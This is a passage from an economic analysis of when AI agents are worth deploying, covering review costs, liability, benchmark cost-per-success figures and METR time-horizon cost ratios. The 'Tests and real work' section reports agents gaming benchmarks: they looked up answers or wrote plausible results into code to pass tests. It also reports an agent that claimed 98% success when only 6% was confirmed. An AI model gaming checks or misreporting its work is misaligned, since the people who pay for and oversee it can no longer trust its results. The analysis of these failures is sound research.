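The same break-even rule applies to the longer tasks discussed earlier. If checking an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, the agent has to succeed more than a fifth of the time to save money, however cheap its tokens are. At the earlier prices, inference costs $17.60 for each hour of human work the agent attempts. Twelve minutes of review per hour of work, at $150 an hour, adds $30, which is 63% of the combined cost. The share is 46% with six minutes of review and 72% with eighteen.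 For the 40-hour task under the Weibull curve, with about 20 attempts per success, review alone would cost about $23,400, nearly four times the $6,000 a person would charge. Dividing the task into parts helps here too, because each failure then wastes only a short review.

### How much checking is worth paying for

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review fields that software reads from documents. Review is worthwhile only if the fall in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. In the worked example, 22 of every 100 attempts are wrong, and review catches 20 of those errors. A hundred reviews cost $1,000, so each caught error costs $50. If an error does less than $50 of damage, even an operator who pays for all the damage should skip the review.

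*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a reviewer should keep checking a draft. It assumes that the draft contains at most one important error and that every further minute of checking has the same chance of finding the error if it is there. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and leaving it in takes up ten hours of someone's time later, then each error found saves 590 minutes. A minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding an existing error, so another minute is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or 0.85%.

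A reviewer who follows this rule checks every draft until the remaining risk is 0.85%, whether the model started with an error rate of 30% or 3%. A better model therefore shortens the review but leaves the remaining error rate unchanged, until the model's own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. A tenfold improvement in the model saves about eleven and a half minutes of checking per draft. The exact result depends on the reviewer's search pattern, and Lijo found that the remaining error rate drifts under others. Still, u may not fall in proportion to the model's error rate, because employers may use the improvement to shorten reviews.

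When nobody can check the result at an acceptable price, the agent's own success rate has to be high enough. METR notes that some tasks of this kind, where reliability is critical, need at least a 98% chance of success to be worth automating. The formula gives an idea of where such a figure comes from. Without review every result goes through, so if the agent succeeds with probability p, it beats an error-free person only when

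p > 1 − (h − c)/L.

If a person does a task for $100 and an error costs $5,000, an agent that uses $2 of inference must succeed 98.04% of the time to match the total cost of a person who makes no errors. Reducing inference to 20 cents lowers the requirement to 98.00%, so the price of tokens has almost no influence on when an agent takes over this task. The person's reliability matters more. If people get the task wrong 1% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of only about 97%.

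The buyer also has to find out whether the agent is that reliable. To be 95% confident that it errs at most 2% of the time, a buyer needs about 150 audited results, all error-free. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% requires 352 error-free results for the same confidence. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. A company can afford such an audit if it processes 100,000 similar invoices a year, but not if it is planning a single merger.

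### The earlier case of computer vision

Before agents were common, economists had already distinguished what AI can do from what is worth automating. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 workplace tasks that computer vision might perform, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would need to be, estimated what such a system would cost over five years, and compared this with the wages it would replace at firms of different sizes. About 36% of jobs in American non-farm businesses included at least one of these tasks, but only 8% included one worth automating. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for vision work.

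Their example is a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save about $14,000 a year, but the standard estimate was $1.77 million to build one and $243,000 a year to maintain it. Even with free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, firms would automate only 49% of vision work, measured by pay, because so much of it is spread in small amounts across small employers.

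A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), considered firms that could automate part of a task. It estimated the share worth automating within single firms at about 11%, mostly through systems that leave some of the work to people, because the last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive. The share rose sharply when many firms used the same system.

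These percentages don't apply to agents. Running a vision model cost almost nothing, but building a separate system for each task was expensive. Agents run on a general model whose development cost is spread over all its users, so a bakery could try an agent for a few dollars. The cost of checking an agent's work is a closer parallel to the engineering cost in the vision study, because it can make a feasible use unprofitable however cheap the computing is.

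The relationship between cost and the share worth automating may carry over better. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs had to fall by the same factor for each equal increase in that share, because the amounts at stake range from under a thousand dollars to over a hundred million. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary of the work, therefore predicts that automation will start where it already pays, then proceed more slowly because further automation will depend on large cost reductions or new business models.

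### Who gains most from cheaper inference

Suppose inference in the worked example becomes ten times cheaper while everything else stays the same. The table compares two operators who review every attempt with one who reviews nothing and leaves the consequences to others. The careless operator has no accepted results, so the table gives its cost per correct result instead. At $2 per attempt, with 78% of attempts correct, that cost is $2.56.

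| Operator | Inference at $2 | Inference at $0.20 | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and pays $50 per undetected error | $16.25 | $14.00 | 14% |
| Reviews and pays $5,000 per undetected error | $140.00 | $137.75 | 2% |
| Skips review and bears no loss | $2.56 | $0.26 | 90% |

All three save about the same amount per result, a little over $2, but they differ in how many new uses that saving makes worthwhile. If the values of possible uses are spread as widely as in the vision study, with about as many between $1 and $10 as between $10 and $100, the number of new uses depends on the proportional fall in cost per result. The price cut then makes about 15 times as many new uses worthwhile for the careless operator as for the first careful one, and about 140 times as many as for the second. However, the vision study measured wages in American firms, and the gains from spam or fraud may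 be distributed differently.

Hostile operators, like careless ones, don't pay for the losses they cause. A fraudster can also often tell from an incoming payment that an attempt worked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to ordinary companies. It sorts tasks by whether automating them costs less than a wage and whether the deployer can afford to check the results. When automation is cheap but checking is unaffordable, a company can still profit from deploying the agent unchecked if others absorb enough of the damage. Catalini and colleagues expect more tasks to fall into this category, because computing drives down the cost of automation, while the cost of checking depends on experts' time and on how long mistakes take to show up. Their model is theoretical, and the conclusion depends on automation getting cheaper faster than checking.

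### Automated checking

That assumption may fail, because cheaper inference also makes AI reviewers cheaper. If an automated check in the worked example cost $1 instead of $10 and caught the same errors, the careful operator with $50 losses would pay $5.00 per accepted result. If inference for both the agent and the reviewer then became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall to $1.63, and most of the careless operator's advantage would disappear. But with $5,000 losses, the cost would still be about $125, because almost all of it comes from errors the check misses.

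For high-loss tasks, the value of another check depends on whether it catches different errors. In the example, review misses one error in eleven. If a second reviewer also missed one in eleven, independently of the first, the loss from undetected errors would fall from $125 to about $12 per accepted result, so almost any second check would be worth buying. If the second reviewer missed the same errors as the first, the loss would stay at $125. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems that check other AI systems to share many blind spots, in which case the work would appear to improve more than it really did.

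Tests so far show useful savings in human review but no reliable substitute for it. Ahuja (*The Checking Problem*, 2026) ran four model families on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person would still have to check to keep errors below 1%. With a plain tool, a person had to check everything. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, review fell to 49% of the output, and errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced review only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and met the limit in 16 of 20. The sample is too small to rank the last two results. But in the worked example, halving human review would save over $6 per accepted result if undetected errors stayed the same, while making inference ten times cheaper would save $2.25.

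More elaborate checking isn't necessarily better. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared ways of using AI to find defects in financial memos. Assuming that 2% of the items were defective, a majority vote among three runs of one agent was usually the cheapest method, as long as the cost of a missed defect was below a threshold of 15 to 55 times that of a false alarm, depending on the model. A team of agents wasn't the cheapest at any ratio up to 200. In the GDPval study, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. These rates suggest that on much professional work no verifier, human or automated, gives a clear verdict.

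An AI reviewer also needs an accurate estimate of the error rate to decide how much to check. In an experiment by Lijo, one model reviewed briefs containing nine figures from company filings. It let no wrong figures through when it was told the drafts' true error rate. When the rate it was given was ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. An operator who wants a cheap review and doesn't measure the error rate could easily underestimate it and let errors through.

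### Returning the loss to the operator

Liability makes the operator pay for some of the damage. In the worked example, review is worthwhile once an undetected error costs the operator more than $50 on average. If the full loss is $5,000, anything more than a 1% chance of having to pay it is enough. Even weak liability may therefore persuade a careless company to do some checking.

An employer that bears only part of the loss from errors may check too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who faces the full ten hours of later work stops when the remaining risk is 0.85%. If the reviewer's employer bears only one of those hours, the same formula gives 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and the employer would use any draft with an error rate below that without looking at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an agent's individual actions, allowing for errors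 that spread through later unreviewed actions. With its illustrative figures, an operator should review everything if the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, but should leave 78% unreviewed if the harm is about a third of that cost. So if the harm is twice the cost of review, an operator that bears all of it would review every action, while one that bears only a sixth would review about 22%.

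Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep paying for expert review in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the deployer. They expect companies to cut review where the harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak. They also expect some sellers to compete by insuring their agents' work. An insurer has a reason to demand checks because it pays for the errors they miss.

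Reputation can have the same effect without a court. In the worked example, a client who receives ten unreviewed results a month has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong result, compared with 22% if someone reviews the work. A supplier who skips review will soon lose clients who can recognise the errors. Reputation gives much less protection when the error takes years to appear, when the customer buys only once or when the harm falls on a third party. Neither liability nor reputation does much to restrain an operator nobody can identify.

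### The order in which uses should arrive

The full condition predicts that agents will first be deployed on tasks that are cheap to check and where undetected errors cause small losses. One example is fixing software that has a good test suite, if the agent works on a copy and can't damage the live system. Another is drafting text that the user would read closely anyway. Inference is a large part of the cost of such tasks, so agents should quickly take on more of them as its price falls. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products, including chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that people could judge in seconds. That fits the prediction, although they made the observation after the fact.

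Deployments on very valuable tasks with reliable checks should also happen early, even when inference is expensive. If an attempt at a mathematical proof costs $5,000 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $250,000 on average. A buyer who values the proof at $1 million can pay that, because a proof checker rejects the failed attempts at little cost. These deployments can happen earlier than predicted by forecasts that consider only whether an agent is cheaper than a person, because there may be no person who can produce the result.

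Professional work that takes a long time to review will probably be automated later and in pieces, with agents doing the parts that are easy to check. The timing depends more on acceptance rates and review costs than on token prices.

Tasks where errors cause large losses and are hard to catch, such as choosing a patient's treatment without a doctor, will probably be among the last that agents take on if the operator has to pay for mistakes. If someone else bears the loss, agents can be deployed on these tasks as early as on the cheapest ones, because the operator needs only enough successes to cover the inference bill. As the price of inference falls, the operator needs fewer successes.

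## What benchmarks that record cost have found

Agent benchmarks long reported only the share of tasks completed. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations should also control for cost, and many benchmarks now record it. Researchers typically give every agent the same tasks and tools, count the tokens each one uses, and multiply by list prices. The resulting figures compare agents' costs under fixed conditions, but usually leave out the cost of human review and of connecting an agent to a company's systems.

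### Choosing the cheapest model

Erol and colleagues first applied the C/R measure to single questions rather than agent tasks. They compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025: lightweight models costing under $1 per million tokens, large general models, and reasoning models. If an expert could solve a problem for less than a model could, they counted the expert's price instead.

Which kind of model was cheapest per correct answer depended on the type of question. For two-digit addition, the lightweight model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents, while the reasoning model o1 cost 400 times as much. For problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning model o3-mini cost $2.03 and Llama-3.1-8B cost $15.33, including payment to an expert for the problems Llama couldn't solve. Large models were cheapest for questions about social stereotypes. For hard science questions, o1 and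 o3-mini cost about $8 and the best large model cost over $10.

Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting over repeated answers to the same question. This was rarely worthwhile, because it multiplied the cost and improved accuracy only slightly. Voting was worthwhile in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle because one wrong move would have made the whole run fail.

Agents can also do damage when they fail, which changes the choice of model. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records and a project board. Each agent had 26 tools and up to 20 steps. Software compared the final state of the databases with the correct one and flagged harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person.

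The last column below adds expected losses to inference costs, as in the full break-even condition, to find the cheapest model for each size of loss. It uses Styles and Miller's results, with their percentages converted back into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a harmful action | Cost per attempt | Cheapest if a harmful action costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 | under $0.13 |
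| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $0.13 to $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 3.0% | $0.067 | $1.20 to $6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | $0.076 | $6 to $24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | $0.182 | $24 to $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | over $30 |

Fable 5 was the most expensive of the 24 models. Running it on all 690 tasks cost about $245 and produced 13 harmful actions, compared with $126 and 17 for Opus 4.8. The extra $119 therefore avoided four harmful actions, at about $30 each. That estimate rests on a very small difference, and if Opus had taken two fewer harmful actions, it would have been about $60. Caching would probably lower the cost per harmful action avoided, because Styles and Miller charged the full input price for about 7,000 tokens of instructions that the agent resends at every step.

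The $30 threshold also excludes the value of Fable completing more tasks. If a person has to finish every task the agent fails, Fable is the cheapest choice once that work costs more than about $13 per task, or ten minutes at $75 an hour, even if harmful actions cost nothing. An operator who bears no losses and doesn't care about unfinished tasks would still choose Qwen3.5, which takes a harmful action on about one task in five but costs 0.4 cents per completed task, compared with 36 cents for Fable.

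These scores may overstate how well the models would perform in real use. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and the simulated inbox holds only 500 emails.

### Stricter definitions of success

*Claw-Eval* ran each task three times. The table covers its 161 general tasks, such as handling email and customer records, and both right-hand columns include the cost of all three attempts. The first of these columns, calculated here from the published pass rates, suits a buyer who needs only one good result and can recognise it. The second suits a buyer who needs the agent to succeed every time.

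| Model | Cost per attempt | Cost per task passed at least once | Cost per task passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | $0.22 | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | $0.29 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | $0.11 | $0.45 | $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | $1.73 | $2.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | $1.89 | $2.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | $2.14 | $2.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | $2.34 | $2.67 |

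If a buyer needs one good result, the models rank in the same order as they do by cost per attempt. Requiring three passes reverses the order of the last three models, including the narrow reversal between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus described earlier, and reduces Opus's price from nine times DeepSeek's to about five times. But the cheapest models succeed on fewer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash passed all three trials on 48% of tasks, and Opus did so on 71%.

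The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was raised from low to high effort, its output tokens multiplied by 2.6 and the share of tasks that it passed three times rose from 32% to 56%. The same change multiplied GPT-5.4's output tokens by 2.3 but raised its share by only about two percentage points.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, applied a much stricter standard. They asked five agents to write tasks for training other AI models. Each agent made 48 attempts. In each attempt, it received an existing task and records of a target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trying to solve it, and had 45 minutes to write a new one. A new task was usable if the target model solved it in one to four of six tries and it had none of eight defects, such as a leaked answer or too close a resemblance to the original.

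| Agent | Cost per attempt | Usable tasks | Cost per usable task | Overall score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.50 | 5 | $4.81 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | $1.53 | 7 | $10.49 | 0.139 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | 9 | $11.88 | 0.184 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | 9 | $18.69 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.77 | 10 | $27.69 | 0.177 |

The overall score also reflects how well a new task tests the target model's known weaknesses. DeepSeek had the lowest score and the lowest price. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at less than half the price. These prices are rough because there were so few usable tasks. A sixth usable task would have cut DeepSeek's price to $4.00.

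DeepSeek's result also shows how the acceptance rule affects the price. Twelve of its tasks had the right difficulty, but seven of them had a disqualifying defect. A buyer who checked only difficulty would have thought each usable task cost $2.00. Luo and colleagues point out that the cheapest way to match the original's difficulty is to stay close to the original, so a careless buyer would pay for near-copies.

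When Kimi had three hours instead of 45 minutes, it produced about three times as many usable tasks, but each attempt cost 3.4 times as much. The cost per usable task barely changed, at $12.62. A higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily make each success cheaper if the agent achieves it by working longer. All these prices exclude the target model's attempts and the judge that checked for defects.

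### Failed attempts cost more than successful ones

Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, asked agents to install a tool that looks for bugs or measures performance, set up a real software project and run the tool on it. They tested four agent designs and four models on 35 pairs of tools and projects. Each run was limited to five hours, $2 and 120 cycles of thinking and acting. Failed runs used 2.77 times as many cycles as successful ones, took 4.07 times as long and cost 1.27 times as much. The limits probably reduced the cost difference, because they stopped some runs that would otherwise have cost more.

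GPT-5-nano had the cheapest tokens but needed the most calls, averaging 78 per task compared with 56 for DeepSeek V3.2, and took three times as long. It could still have been cheaper per attempt, since its input tokens cost less than a tenth as much as DeepSeek's. Its low success rate was a bigger drawback. The best of the four agent designs completed 54% of the tasks with GPT-5-nano, 91% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 94% with Gemini 3 Flash.

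Other measurements also show failed runs costing more than successful ones, but the size of the gap varies. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which covers coding, research and customer service, reports that failed runs cost 20 to 54% more. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent software on a single programming task, the median failed run read 2.2 times as many tokens as the median completed run. The largest gap is on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on each task it failed and $101 on each it solved.

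Difficulty explains part of this, because hard tasks cost more even when the agent succeeds. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) found that an attempt at a software issue that agents rarely solve cost 1.69 times as much as an attempt at one of medium difficulty. Difficulty can't explain the gap in the single-task comparison, but differences between the agents might.

Counting only successful runs understates the cost of a success. GPT-6 Astra's cost per solved task was $101 when only the tasks it solved were counted, but $838, more than eight times as much, when its failures were included. At least 83% of every model's budget in that benchmark went to tasks it never solved.

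As with retries, the last few successes are especially expensive. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop computer tasks, the tokens needed for each additional percentage point of tasks completed rose about tenfold among the strongest agents, the best of which completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

### The software around the model

Two agents that use the same model can have very different costs per success, because the surrounding software determines which tools the model has, what it rereads and when it stops. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the accuracy of the most expensive model was available for less. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy. Two web-browsing agents differed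 by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run on the benchmark and the other $1,577. They used different models as well as different software, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

A later result on the same leaderboard does hold the model constant. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model completed 42.2% of 45 tasks for a total of $168.99 with the benchmark's own agent software. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists the same model at 77.8% for $87.16 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This lowers the cost per success from $8.89 to $2.49, and to about $2.03 after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. They now consider CORE-Bench solved and have stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while they measure reliability,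 so it mostly covers models from 2025.

Bouzenia and colleagues' own agent design, running on DeepSeek V3.2, cost about $0.38 per success. The cost rose to $0.75 when they removed the rule that the agent work through fixed stages (environment, tool, project, then analysis). They ran the 35 tasks only once in that test, but the gap is large. A company may therefore be able to halve its cost per success by changing its agent's design, without waiting for a cheaper or better model.

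A buyer can also pay a lot for a small increase in success rate. The top system on *The Open Agent Leaderboard* completes 73% of tasks at $8.54 per attempt, while a simpler system with a cheaper model completes 62% at $0.66. Moving from the cheaper system to the top one costs about $72 for each additional success.

### How precise the rankings are

Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed the Princeton leaderboard's records. For each of seven benchmarks, they listed the agents that no cheaper agent matched in accuracy, then tested whether each step up in price brought a statistically clear gain. In 27 of 35 steps, it did not. On a set of 48 software issues, the leading agent cost $170.78 and solved seven more issues than one that cost $34.16, but this difference could have been due to chance. A test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 percentage points or more.

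The seven extra fixes may be worth buying even though the gain is uncertain. If the difference was real, each one cost about $20, which many companies would pay.

The recorded costs contain errors too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from token counts and found that the typical published figure was right, but that one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because the log counted cached tokens twice. The leaderboard also listed some runs of OpenAI's o3 at five times their cost because it used prices from before a price cut. Caching can also fail during the test itself. The figure given above for GLM-5.3 in *AutoDataBench* is Luo and colleagues' estimate of the cost with a working cache, and the actual cost was more than four times that. Differences of a few per cent between agents therefore mean little, and even a fivefold difference needs checking.

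### Tests and real work

Which model is cheaper can depend on the tasks. On *OmniStepBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $0.65 per text task and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.21. In sessions where people brought their own work, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gives median costs of $4.12 for Astra and $6.17 for Opus, both at maximum effort. Different effort settings may explain some of the reversal, but a company would be unwise to choose between the two models based on the benchmark's prices alone.

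Real instructions are also less clear than most test questions. One *Claw-Eval* task asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three trials because they wrote to one of the three without asking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured the effect of adding hazards to otherwise identical tasks and found that one type eliminated about 42 of every 100 successes. At the same spending per attempt, that would raise the cost per success by about 70%.

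Some successes recorded on benchmarks aren't real. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online or wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. These shortcuts can make an agent look both cheap and successful. An agent's own report of success is even less reliable than benchmark tests. In Bouzenia and colleagues' study, one agent design running on GPT-5-mini claimed success on 98% of tasks, but manual checks confirmed only 6%. Anyone who relied on its claims would have underestimated its cost per success by a factor of about 16.

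In *Claw-Eval*, an AI judge with the full record of each run still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that software checks had found. Paying a person to look for such problems could easily cost more than the inference, as it did in the GDPval study.

Connecting an agent to real systems adds further costs. In about 40% of the failures that Kapoor and colleagues examined on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. An employer would have to pay someone to fix these problems, on top of the inference bill.

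## Do frontier agents cost more than people?

The most capable agents tend to use the most computing power, so their success on increasingly long tasks may partly reflect growing budgets. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) argued that this was probably happening and that the best agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. Judging by token counts from METR's individual runs, however, successful attempts cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen as models have improved.

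### Hourly costs from METR's chart

Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by taking a task at its 50% time horizon and dividing what the agent spends by the hours a person would need. An agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If time horizons and costs per task both tripled every year, the hourly cost would stay the same. If costs grew faster than horizons, METR's trend would increasingly show what agents can do at any price, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing.

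METR's total spending on each model doesn't reveal this cost, because METR wants to find the longest tasks a model can manage and keeps spending until performance stops improving, sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the 50% horizon each agent reaches as its budget per task increases. The line for people is nearly straight, because eight hours of an engineer's time costs about eight times as much as one hour. The agents' lines rise and then flatten.

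Ord marked two points on each agent's line. At the "sweet spot", the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Below that budget, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it, by less than 1%. At the "saturation point", it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%. Ord says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the lines appear to level off.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so its budget per task rose from about $10 to $240. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour,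 almost three times as much as the engineer.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that practical uses would fall further behind METR's trend over time, because each new ability would be too expensive to be practical until its price fell.

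Ord thought the true costs of OpenAI's newer models could be several times lower than his figures, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an especially expensive model. If the estimate was three times too high, o3 would have cost about $117 an hour at its full horizon, slightly less than the engineer. He also had data on only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate trend lines. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows the same relationship for more models, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

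### What individual runs cost

METR's published data include the result and token count of most runs and the time each task takes a person, which allows a task-by-task cost comparison. For each model, the comparison uses the tasks it solved that take a person between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon. The median inference cost for frontier models was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

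Agents are so cheap on these tasks partly because they take fewer actions than people do. METR notes that agents can often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions, and that they have less to look up.

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. On Ord's chart, the same model needed a budget of $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon. Some of the difference comes from the o1 prices, but the main problem is that Ord treats a spending limit as the cost of a task.

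The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on each task, and an agent that reaches it without finishing fails the task. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks raise it. To reach its full horizon, an agent needs a budget large enough for those long tasks. Ord divides that budget by the horizon, which may be much shorter than the tasks that required it.

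A simple example shows how this can make the hourly cost appear to rise. Suppose an agent always spends $1 for each hour a person would need. It solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, and the test contains equal numbers of each. Its 50% horizon is four hours, but reaching that takes a spending limit of $16 per task. With a $4 limit, it finishes no 16-hour tasks, and the fitted horizon falls to about three hours. Ord's method would give an hourly cost of $1.33 at the lower limit and $4 at the higher one, although the agent never spent more than $1 per hour of human work.

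We applied a version of Ord's method to the run data, using estimated market prices, and got costs of $5 to $59 an hour, depending on the model. All of these are below his figure of $120 an hour for an engineer. But they are also 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

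The run data are therefore the better guide to what a typical task costs. Ord's figures are still relevant to a buyer who wants even a model's rare successes on its longest tasks, because that buyer has to set a high limit. Most employers can set a lower limit and give the remaining tasks to people.

### Progress under a spending limit

If Ord's predicted lag is real, progress should look slower when agents have to stay within a small fraction of the human cost. The run data allow a test of this too. An affordable 50% horizon is the longest task for which

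P(success) × P(cost is within the limit, given success) ≥ 0.5.

If an agent solves 60% of tasks of a given length, and 90% of those successes are within the cost limit, then it solves 54% of the tasks within the limit, so its affordable horizon is at least that task length. For an eight-hour task that a person would do at $150 an hour, a limit of 1/32 of the human cost is $37.50.

From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a quarter of the human cost, capped at 1/32 of it, or not capped. For 80% success, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The strictest caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones stayed within them for the trend to continue.

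A cost limit still shortens the horizon at any given date. With a median cost ratio of 3%, a limit of 1/32 excludes nearly half of a model's successes near its full horizon. But if the horizon doubles every three months, a limit that halves it delays affordable use by only three months. The delay stays constant as long as the full and cost-limited horizons grow at the same rate, whereas Ord expected the delay to grow.

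The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this has not been tested. Some of the earlier growth may also have been unusually easy, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI.

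### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% figure counts only successful runs. At the 50% horizon, including failures would double the cost ratio to 6% if they cost the same as successes. If failures cost as much more than successes as they did for GPT-6 Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the ratio would rise to about 23%. That is probably too high for METR's tasks near the horizon, because the failed tasks on that benchmark were harder. In METR's data, including failures raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but made little difference for most other models.

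Successful runs may also be unusually cheap. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can take an agent very different numbers of steps, and the agent is probably more likely to solve the one that takes fewer. Among successful runs, the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, probably because agents solve only the easiest of the long tasks. The tasks an agent hasn't solved could be much more expensive. At the 80% horizon, where agents solve most tasks and this selection is weaker, the cost ratio is still well below 1, although o1-preview and o1 are noticeably more expensive there.

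The prices are estimates as well. Most of METR's records give only a total token count, so the calculation multiplies that count by the simple average of a model's input and output prices. At $8 and $40 per million tokens, that average is $24. If 97% of the tokens were input, as in *CFAgentBench*, the real price would be about $9 per million, even before any discount for caching, and the 3% would be too high. However, the simple average was reasonably accurate for a few runs whose exact costs METR had recorded. METR also used different agent software for different models, which makes their costs harder to compare, but the software would have to change costs by a factor of several to hide a strong trend.

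Errors in the human cost could move the ratio in either direction. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. A similar error in the human cost could make the ratio as low as 1.3% or as high as 7%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If human costs rose by the same proportion, the ratio would fall to between 2% and 2.4%.

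METR's testers were skilled but new to each project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. If they took a third of the time at the same wage, an agent's cost would go from 3% of the human's to 9%.

None of these corrections makes the inference on a typical solved task cost as much as a person. But an employer doesn't save 97%. Under the one-try procedure from the GDPval study, if review takes a fifth of the time the task would take a person and half the attempts fail, the total is

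3% + 20% + 50% = 73% of the human cost.

Free inference would reduce the total cost to 70% of the human price. If inference cost 30% of the human price instead of 3%, the total would be 100% and the employer would save nothing. So an error as large as the gap between Ord's method and the run data could determine whether an agent is worth using.

### Buying progress on an open-ended problem

METR's time-horizon tasks have a clear finishing point, and software can usually check whether the agent reached it. Many research problems have no such point, because a better result is always possible. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" for this kind of work. It is the budget at which a person and an agent make equal progress when each has that amount to spend. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones.

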